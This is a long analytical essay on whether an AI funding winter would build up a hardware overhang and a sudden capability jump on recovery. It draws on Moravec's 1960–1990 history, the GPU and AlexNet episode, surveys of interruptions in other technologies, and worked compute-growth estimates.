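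Limited compute is one of the most likely obstacles to accelerating AI progress, because it restricts how many experiments AI researchers can run at once. Training each new generation of models also takes months. Forethought replies that better algorithms let experiments and training runs use less compute, so both could keep getting faster on the same chips. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They note that the limited data available would rule out this acceleration if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

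A long AI winter would be hard to sustain if AI research were successfully automated. If AI systems kept improving themselves on old chips, AI products would get better even without new investment, giving customers and investors a reason to return. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A winter long enough for much unused computing power to accumulate would therefore probably have to start before such a system worked, or because it had failed to deliver what its developers promised.

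## What earlier interruptions in AI and other technologies show

AI has already been through one long period in which computers got much faster but most AI programs did not. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). He described those decades as a frozen winter and the 1990s as the thaw. That winter and thaw are the closest case on record to the winter and recovery in the forecast.

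### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI programs got no faster because researchers kept moving to cheaper computers.

| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Somewhat under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

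In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their funders, who paid for medium-sized machines instead. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and for most of the 1970s researchers made do with ageing PDP-10s that ran at slightly under 1 MIPS. Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5 MIPS machine late in the decade, but only as a gift from the manufacturer. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s, but more research groups were sharing it.

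Lack of money explains only part of this, because the two AI winters cover about nine of the thirty years. In a chart of the same history titled *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998) adds that the number of computers in AI research rose as funding fell, so each project had a smaller machine. Researchers who had waited their turn on shared computers were delighted to have their own. A thousand 1 MIPS workstations can do a thousand times as much work as one, but they don't make any single program faster. Some researchers also believed that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

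By 1990 a 1 MIPS computer was cheap enough that nobody needed a cheaper one. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of the chart, reports that the cost per machine then levelled off at a few thousand dollars while computing power doubled every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

### A thousandfold backlog without a jump

The overhang in 1990 came from lower prices rather than idle machines. At personal computer prices, $1 million would have bought 1,000 MIPS, and supercomputers that fast already existed. A research project with a 1960s budget could so have had roughly a thousand times the computing power that projects actually used.

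Researchers took ten years to reach 1,000 MIPS because nobody restored those budgets. They kept spending a few thousand dollars per machine and waited for the machines to improve. Moravec estimates that computers in general were also doubling in performance every 12 months by the late 1990s, so AI programs gained speed only about as fast as the industry did. This matches the green line in Stein-Perlman's sketch of possible recoveries, where progress resumes at its normal rate but does not catch up. The gap between AI machines and the largest computers did not close either. In 1998 the fastest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS, several thousand times the speed of a typical AI machine.

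AI still gained a great deal when the winter ended. Computers began to read varied typefaces, recognise continuous speech and drive vehicles across country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years.

These gains came in steps. In Moravec's experience of computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated patch of grey, 100 MIPS to follow a road and 1,000 MIPS to build a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. If computing power doubles every year, each tenfold step takes a little over three years. Researchers also had to change their methods. The best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully handcrafted, whereas programs at 100 MIPS had so many settings that a learning procedure could adjust them better than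 a person.

Another set of data seems at first to contradict the freeze. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 landmark systems and found that the computation used in training doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. Over Moravec's thirty years, that is again about a 100,000-fold increase. But the early systems were tiny. On this trend, training a landmark system took about 700,000 operations in 1960 and 80 billion in 1990. A computer that did a million operations per second could have finished the first in under a second and the second in about a day. Researchers could train far larger systems on computers that were no faster, just by leaving them running. (Only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, so the trend is rough.)

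### Whether pooling the machines would have helped

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether the pace of AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest computer any researcher could use. He noted that if it was the typical one, Moravec's argument had the odd implication that funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

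Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, even if everyone had pooled their funds. He said that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have made each of those sites 100 times as powerful, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by this logic, the surviving sites would still have had ten times as much computing power each.

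Moravec then made a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer that costs $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves annually, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The researchers have enough computing power in year 20. If funders keep only ten researchers and give each a computer costing $10 million a year, they have enough in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

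Hanson answered that if adding researchers brought no loss of efficiency, the best plan would be to stop AI research at once and hire millions of researchers on the day hardware became cheap enough. Few people would expect that plan to work, since some research has to wait for the results of earlier research. The forecast of a jump after a winter depends on a milder version of the assumption that researchers can be added without losing efficiency. Moravec himself conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 million MIPS, other bottlenecks would appear.

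Moravec's experience with the Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer, shows one of them. A handful of AI laboratories received versions with 4,096 small processors, but the processors exchanged data slowly. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while the ordinary computer on his desk ran at 20 MIPS. Other users had similar trouble, and the machines stood largely unused even though the laboratories were short of computing power.

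### Chess, where the computers kept coming

Computer chess avoided the freeze. From 1960, companies including IBM, Control Data and Cray lent chess programmers their best machines because a winning program was excellent publicity. Oil companies and intelligence agencies also kept their AI work on large computers because it was profitable. The best chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov that year, could examine positions as fast as a general-purpose computer running at about 3 million MIPS, which is roughly 6,000 times the power of a typical AI machine in 1998.

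Chess is only a loose guide to what steady access to large computers might have done in other areas of AI, because its rules are simple and a program can use extra speed directly to search deeper. Hanson objected that Moravec had drawn his evidence from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because those problems needed fast computers. These researchers worked on problems where they thought the obstacle was the program's lack of knowledge. Moravec answered that they were mistaken, because most human intelligence is unconscious and takes vast amounts of computation as well as knowledge. Language models, which acquire their knowledge through enormous training runs, largely support his view. In the 1990s, though, nobody knew how to turn computation into knowledge that way, and they would not have learned how just by having a thousand times more computation.

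### Gaming chips and the breakthrough of 2012

AI came closest to a sudden gain from hardware that others had paid for when neural network researchers began using gaming chips. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but their computers were the wrong kind. An ordinary processor carries out instructions largely in sequence and spends much of its time waiting for memory, whereas a neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Several groups built special machines for neural networks, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them.

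Gamers provided that market. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits the large and competitive video game industry with driving down the price of GPUs. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system that let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. Two years later, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* reported training large networks up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reported a speedup of more than 40 times and a record score on a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits. Its training method was backpropagation, which it called "ancient".

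This fits the definition of a hardware overhang well, because anyone with a few thousand dollars and the right programming skills could suddenly do dozens of times more training. The researchers also worked in a field that had been through its own winter. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that AI researchers had largely rejected neural networks by the early 1970s, and that psychologists and other cognitive scientists revived them in the 1980s.

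AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, won over the rest of the field when it won the annual ImageNet contest in 2012, five years after CUDA. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained it on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom and spent a year adjusting it. The chips alone would not have been enough. AlexNet also needed the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, which was several orders of magnitude larger than any before it and was completed only in 2009. A Swiss laboratory's network had won four image contests using GPUs in 2011, but on smaller collections, and most computer vision specialists took little notice.

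Google had recently trained a network to recognise cats and other things in YouTube images, using 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reports training networks of comparable size on three machines with gaming cards. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the gaming-card system at about $20,000.

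The saving took considerable work. Coates and colleagues' first program for the most important calculation ran at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion, so they changed the structure of the neural network to suit the chips and wrote new code. They also had to buy much faster links between machines, because sending one set of results over an ordinary computer network took at least eight seconds, while the chips calculated them in milliseconds.

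### How fast compute and capability grew

Training compute began to grow much faster when researchers discovered gaming chips, but it did not suddenly jump. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, compared with every 21 months before. They saw no noticeable jump in compute when the faster growth began, and dating that change to 2012 instead of 2010 barely affected their results. But their wider dataset shows a separate group of much larger models from late 2015, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo. They attribute these larger models to the budgets of large companies.

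By a rough calculation, the original backlog can explain little of this growth. Training compute had been growing about 1.5-fold a year and then grew about 4.3-fold, so each year it moved further above its old trend by a factor of almost three. A single 50-fold gain from switching to GPUs would account for less than four years of that, but the faster growth has lasted for more than a decade. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending and a smaller share to better hardware.

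AI's ability to recognise images may have jumped a little in 2012. The best entry in the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, mislabelled 28.2% of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Every entry in 2011 was wrong at least 25% of the time, and in 2012 AlexNet was wrong 16.4% of the time. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* equates AlexNet's improvement to three years of earlier progress if one counts errors directly, and to four or six years on two other scales that treat each further reduction in errors as harder than the last. All three figures rest on only two years of earlier results, which are barely enough to establish a trend.

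A jump of three to six years on one task is about what we would expect from a 50-fold gain under an optimistic reading of the overhang argument. The jump transformed computer vision research within a few years, but it caused no sudden shock outside the field, because labelling photographs somewhat better had few immediate consequences and language models were still years away.

The episode is an imperfect guide to a future winter, because the chips happened to suit an idea that researchers already had. Hooker warns that hardware designed around one kind of AI makes it harder to try others. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance collapses on GPUs and TPUs. An AI winter might begin because today's methods had stopped improving. If the idea that ended it needed different hardware, millions of leftover AI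 chips could be of little use.

### Several hundred graphs of other technologies

Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* is the most systematic search for overhangs outside AI. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. He looked for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

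The nearest match was the land speed record, the highest speed of any vehicle over a measured kilometre or mile. The record rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Apart from one new record in 1947, it changed little until 1963. It then climbed extremely fast for two years.

Engines had kept improving in the meantime. Jet engines came out of the war, but at first only the armed forces could get them. They became easier for private buyers to obtain after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958, and in 1963 a jet-propelled car broke the land speed record. This is close to what the overhang argument predicts.

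Even here, the land speed record did not quite return to its 1920–1940 trend, and it stalled again after two years. The timing also weakens the argument that the interruption caused the burst of progress. The burst came 18 years after the war ended in 1945, once a new type of engine had reached the civilian market, rather than when people were free to build fast cars again. After an earlier pause, the record resumed growing at about its old rate.

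Optical cables fit the expected pattern better than anything else in the survey. The standard measure of their performance, bandwidth multiplied by distance, rose steadily, paused, and then rose quickly back to its old trend, where it stayed for more than a decade. Heninger does not count this case because the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three that worked only together, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain.

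Particle accelerators show a similar pattern. Each design gave smaller and smaller improvements until physicists invented a new one. Collision energy then rose quickly for a while.

Heninger had good reason to exclude both, since he was asking what would happen after a government ban. The exclusion is less clearly right for AI winters, because investors may abandon AI when a technical problem has stopped its progress. Solving that problem may then bring several years' gains at once, as it did in optical cables. These cases support the idea that new designs can cause a jump, but they are not evidence that cheap inputs pile up and cause one by themselves.

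There is too little data on the two legal cases to conclude much. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it, so alcohol might have suddenly become cheaper in America when the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after. Consumption was lower after the ban than before it, which suggests that the price did not fall much, though drinking habits could have changed for other reasons.

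Nuclear power has not recovered from its interruption, so it shows only what people expect from a recovery. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules raised costs. Supporters of nuclear power argue that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If they expected a full overhang, they would extend the earlier downward trend to the present and predict a millionfold fall. Their smaller estimate is sensible, because a reactor needs a certain amount of steel and concrete.

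### The warships

Readers of the survey proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as another case. The great powers limited their battleships from 1922 until the limits broke down in 1936. Aircraft improved greatly during that time, which made aircraft carriers far more useful. One reader, counting a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, estimated that the United States had the equivalent of about seven carriers when it entered World War II and about 61 in 1945.

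That is an eightfold increase in four years, and it surprised Japan's planners. Heninger found data on total tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He then concluded that the data were unreliable, in places off by a factor of about ten. A specialist in naval history also objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would not have had thirty large ones in 1945 if there had been neither treaties nor war.

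The specialist's objection is convincing. A navy's size depends mostly on how much a country decides to spend, and a country fighting for survival will spend almost anything. An emergency could likewise restore AI funding far faster than private investors would. If a government decided during a winter that advanced AI was a military necessity, it could buy the cheap chips within a year or two, without waiting for customers to return.

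### How much these cases can settle

Most of the several hundred graphs do not test the overhang argument, because they could not have shown an overhang. A graph can show one only if an outside event stopped work on a technology, one of the technology's main inputs kept improving, the interruption ended, and somebody recorded what happened. Heninger does not say how many graphs met all of these conditions. He reports many pauses followed by similar or slower growth. These count against the argument, but some of them may have had internal causes or happened when the inputs had also stopped improving.

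The strength of this evidence depends on how many genuine interruptions the survey included. If 30% of such interruptions ended in a full return to trend, someone who examined five would still have about a one in six chance of finding no example, and someone who examined ten would have about a 3% chance. If the survey included only a handful, its result is compatible with overhangs being fairly common.

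Some examples are probably missing because of the choice of data. A technology that nobody builds for ten years has no prices to record, so it may drop out of a database of costs. Many of the graphs had no clear trend to return to. A search for complete recoveries also tends to miss partial ones, such as Stein-Perlman's blue line, especially when the data are noisy.

Overhangs may also be rare in valuable technologies because somebody usually makes money by using a much better input when it becomes available. Heninger remarks that if land speed records had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner. In an AI winter, companies that had kept their customers might similarly start using better hardware soon after it became available.

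AI's dependence on computing power may make it an exception. Most industrial inputs improve slowly. If engines get 3% better each year, a five-year interruption leaves an unused gain of 16%, which would barely show on a graph. At the recent rate of improvement that Epoch AI finds for AI chips, the gain would be about sevenfold. Hardly any of the technologies in Heninger's collections could have built up a backlog of that size, so their smooth recoveries are weak evidence of what would happen if a technology did.

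AI's own history is therefore the better evidence, although it includes only two cases. Moravec's numbers are also rough, and he was using them to argue that computing power sets the pace of AI. Sandberg, commenting on the article in 1998, warned that MIPS ratings vary with the test and the computer's design, so they are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. An error of that size is too small to obscure the difference between a flat line and a 100,000-fold rise.

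In both cases, AI took years to absorb a large gain in affordable computing power. Spending per project never recovered after 1990, and AI only kept pace with the computer industry. When spending recovered after 2010, training compute grew three times as fast each year as before, but there was no visible jump. Neither case shows what would happen if investors brought back tens of billions of dollars within a year. Customers outside AI also kept paying for better chips in both periods, and they would do much less of that in a winter that began now.

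## How large the jump could be: worked estimates

Let *J* be the computation in the largest training run that a developer can afford when investment returns after a winter, divided by the computation in the largest run anyone did before it. If *J* is 10, the first big run after the winter can use ten times as much computation as the old record.

Developers can get this computation by buying new chips or by taking over old ones:

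New chips: J = r^T × (spending after ÷ spending before)

Existing chips: J = S × (share after ÷ share before)

For new chips, *r* is the yearly gain in price-performance, *T* is the length of the winter in years, and "spending" is the budget for one training run. For existing chips, *S* is the fraction that survive, and "share" is the fraction of the world's AI chips that one run uses.

A third formula converts *J* into the time that the boom would have needed to produce the same increase:

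Years of boom growth = ln J ÷ ln g

Here *g* is the factor by which training compute grows each year during the boom. Epoch AI estimates it at about 5 for leading language models since 2020, with a likely range of 4 to 6. If *J* is 25, it equals two years of growth at the boom rate, because 5 × 5 = 25.

### Eight years with the old budget

Suppose that a winter lasts eight years, price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, and a developer then spends exactly what the old record run cost. *J* is 1.4⁸, or about 15. If training compute had been quadrupling every year before the winter, a 15-fold increase equals about two years of growth at that rate.

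Current measurements raise both inputs slightly. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, with a likely range of 1.36 to 1.66. That makes *J* about 24, but *g* also rises from 4 to 5, so the result is still two years.

| Yearly gain in computation per dollar | *J* after eight years | Years of boom growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
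| 1.49 for three years, then 1.15 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.32 (GPUs, 2006–2021) | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.49 | 24 | 2.0 |
| 1.66 | 58 | 2.5 |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a winter that starts soon, because chipmakers would finish the designs they had already mostly paid for and then slow down.

If the budget stays the same, each year of winter adds the equivalent of ln *r* ÷ ln *g* years of boom growth to the overhang. That is three months if *r* is 1.49 and about one month if *r* is 1.15.

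Two years of growth would still be a large step. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in step with compute. At the 2019 to 2025 rate, that length would grow about 11-fold in two years. An AI that succeeded at day-long tasks half the time would then succeed half the time at tasks that take about two working weeks. This is an upper estimate, because the model assumes that methods improve alongside compute, and a winter would slow that improvement.

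How sudden the step would be depends on how quickly developers could install the chips and work up to a full-sized run. If that took two years, AI would advance no faster than it did during the boom.

### Three years and the old chips

A three-year winter gives chips less time to improve but leaves more of the old ones working. If 61% survive, which is close to what a four-year working life implies, and one run's share of the stock rises fivefold, *J* is about 3, or eight months of boom growth.

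Without the rise in share, *J* would be 0.61, and the largest run on old chips would be smaller than the record. The result therefore depends on how large a share of the surviving chips one developer could gather.

There is enough hardware for a fivefold rise. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 0.9% of the computation that the 16 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025 could have done in 100 days. A run five times as large would need about 720,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 2 data centre alone had 1.5 million by November 2026. A 100-day run on the whole site would use about ten times as much computation as Grok 4's. If a crash came before anyone had done such a run, *J* could be about 6, even with 61% survival. An undisclosed run may already have used more computation than Grok 4's, which would lower *J*.

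A developer could also devote more of its own chips to the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of its spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

If OpenAI raised its share to MiniMax's level, its final runs could be 2.4 times as large, and with 61% of chips surviving, *J* would be only 1.4. Raising the share fivefold would take almost half of OpenAI's research compute and leave far less for experiments. MiniMax may need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders. After a winter, the leading developer would have no one to copy and would have years of untried methods to test at scale.

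New chips bought with a restored budget would add to the computing power of the old ones. The two values of *J* add rather than multiply because both compare computation with the same old record. Three years of improvement at a factor of 1.49 a year gives a *J* of 3.3 for the new chips. With the old chips' 3, a developer could do a run a little over six times the size of the record, equal to slightly more than a year of growth at the boom's rate. The real figure would be lower if the two generations of chips worked poorly together.

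### Twenty years, starting small

A very large *J* requires a long winter that begins while AI is still a small field. If computation per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year for twenty years, each dollar buys 837 times as much. If spending on one run also rises a hundredfold, *J* is about 84,000. At 1.49-fold a year, each dollar buys about 2,900 times as much, and the same rise in spending gives a *J* of about 290,000, which is nearly eight years of boom growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, so a twenty-year run at this rate has a precedent.

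The cost of electricity would probably reduce the gain. An H100 and five years of power for it cost about $33,000, of which $3,000 is for electricity. Suppose that chips become 2,900 times cheaper for the same work but only 200 times as energy-efficient, which is the central estimate of the limit for today's type of chip. The same work then costs about $25, of which $15 is for electricity. The total gain is 1,300-fold rather than 2,900-fold, and *J* falls to 130,000. Measured in years of boom growth, the jump shrinks only slightly, from 7.8 to 7.3.

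A hundredfold rise in spending would be much harder from today's level than from the level in 2020. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train. A hundred times that is $500 million, roughly what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. Another hundredfold rise would bring the cost to $50 billion, as much as OpenAI has committed to spend on all its compute in 2026. This case fits a winter that began in 2020 much better than one that begins in 2027.

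Almost three of the 7.8 years come from extra spending. That money would not have accumulated during the winter either, and a field that had never stopped could also have raised it.

### Testing the 32,000-fold estimate

The reader of RobertM's post multiplied three factors to estimate a roughly 32,000-fold gain after a three-year pause. The table compares each factor with rough values, based on current evidence, for a pause during which customers keep paying and for a winter after which investors restore the old budget.

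| Factor over three years | Reader's estimate | Pause | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 64 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Better methods | 64 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Spending on one run | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | about 32,000 | about 530 | about 12 |

The 64-fold hardware factor is hard to defend. The reader started from one gaming card that ran AI models four times as fast as its predecessor, then assumed the same gain every year at the same price. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought only about 2.5 times as much performance as at the start of 2023, even though those were boom years. Nvidia's GB300, which it began selling in volume in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 it launched in 2016, a gain of about 1.49-fold a year. At that rate, a 64-fold gain would take more than ten years.

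The factor for better methods is reasonable for a boom. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is about a 20-fold reduction over three years, with an uncertainty range of 6-fold to 256-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an improvement of 2- to 6-fold a year, which puts the reader's fourfold in the middle. Epoch AI's best guess, which also covers the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

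These rates come from years when training runs were growing quickly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to separate methods that one company keeps to itself (the industry's "secret sauce") from methods that everyone shares. It finds that shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. The table's 3.5 for a winter comes from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for very small training runs.

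The reader's spending factor was low for a boom. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, which compounds to 43-fold in three years. After a winter, the factor is 1 if investors restore the old budget and less than 1 if they spend less.

Another reason to doubt the reader's estimate is that it implies a laboratory that stopped for three years could use about four times as much computation as one that never stopped. The hardware and spending factors together make training runs 512 times as large, while three more years of boom growth would have made them 125 times as large.

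### What better methods would add

Gundlach and colleagues' result for small runs implies that methods might improve about 1.5-fold a year during a winter. In the simplest version of Whitfill and colleagues' equations, if compute for experiments stays constant, efficiency instead rises by a fixed amount each year, about 1.1 times its level at the start of the winter. The two approaches nearly agree over three years, but over twenty years the first gives a 3,300-fold gain and the second a 23-fold gain.

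The next table multiplies these gains by the earlier values of *J*. To convert the totals into years, it uses *From AGI to ASI*'s estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and methods, has been growing about tenfold a year. (Dividing by the growth in training compute alone would exaggerate the jump, because the boom also brought better methods.)

| Case | *J* without better methods | Gain from methods | Total | Years of boom growth |
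|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, old chips | 3 | 3.4–4.3 | 10–13 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Eight years, same budget | 24 | 10–26 | 240–620 | 2.4–2.8 |
| Twenty years, 100 times the budget | 290,000 | 23–3,300 | 7 million–1 billion | 6.8–9.0 |

Better methods make the totals much larger, but measured in years of boom growth, they add less than a year to each of the two shorter cases. In the longest case, the slower estimate of progress in methods lowers the number of years.

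The share of the total gain that would arrive suddenly depends on whether the methods work on small models. If they do, people benefit from each method as researchers find it, and the jump when funding returns after eight years is still 24-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better methods do nothing until training runs grow. In that case, AI does not improve during the winter, and the first large runs bring a gain of 240-fold or more.

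Epoch AI thinks that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may explain much of the measured progress. Good datasets, like ideas, can survive a winter, and developers can test many improvements to data on small models. But leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, and they would probably cut that spending in a crisis. Researchers can also save compute by training a small model on a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This method would help poorly funded laboratories approach the pre-winter frontier, but it would do less to advance it.

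### Why the boom's trend would stay far ahead

Eight more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by about 390,000. A developer that could afford 24 times the old record after an eight-year winter would therefore fall short of that trend by a factor of about 16,000.

The gap is so wide because the boom depended mainly on rising spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grew 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. Together, these rates imply 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the growth Epoch AI finds. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth. At most the other quarter would continue during a winter, even if chips improved as fast as before.

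Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three sources. Each year, the chips in leading training runs became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Using more chips and running them for longer both cost money, so neither would keep increasing in a winter. The length of runs was close to its limit anyway. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that on recent trends developers will reach that length around 2027.

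However, eight more years of the boom is not a realistic comparison. OpenAI spent $500 million on final training runs in 2024. If that spending grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $11 trillion in 2032, roughly a tenth of world output. OpenAI's projections show compute growth slowing after about 2028. Epoch AI adds that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold yearly growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year.

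Without a winter, training runs might more plausibly grow fivefold a year for two more years and then 2.5-fold a year for six, the rate at which Epoch AI finds new chip capacity has been growing. They would then be about 6,100 times as large as at the start, still 250 times as large as those of the developer that had waited out the winter.

If spending would have levelled off anyway, a developer with a constant budget would also reach 24 times the old record after eight years, just by buying better chips. The winter would then not change the size of the largest run by the end, but it would compress eight years of gradual growth into the recovery.

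### Which input matters most

For new chips, which input matters most depends on how long the winter lasts. Suppose that returning investors might spend between half and three times the old budget, and that price-performance might improve between 1.15- and 1.66-fold a year. The uncertainty about spending changes *J* by a factor of six however long the winter lasts. The uncertainty about price-performance changes it by a factor of three after three years and 19 after eight. The two matter equally after about five years.

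A threefold increase in spending is small by the boom's standards. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Chips improving 1.49-fold a year take almost three years to improve as much as OpenAI's spending grows in one. So after a short winter, the size of the new budgets would be a better guide to the jump than the price of chips.

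For old chips, the share used in a single run usually affects *J* more than the share that still work. In a three-year winter, extending the chips' working life from four years to six raises the number that still work, and therefore *J*, by a little over half. Dividing research compute as MiniMax does, instead of as OpenAI does, raises *J* 2.4-fold, and using the whole of Colossus 2 for one run raises it about tenfold. But if chips last only three years, hardly any still work after the winter, and concentrating them in one run makes no difference.
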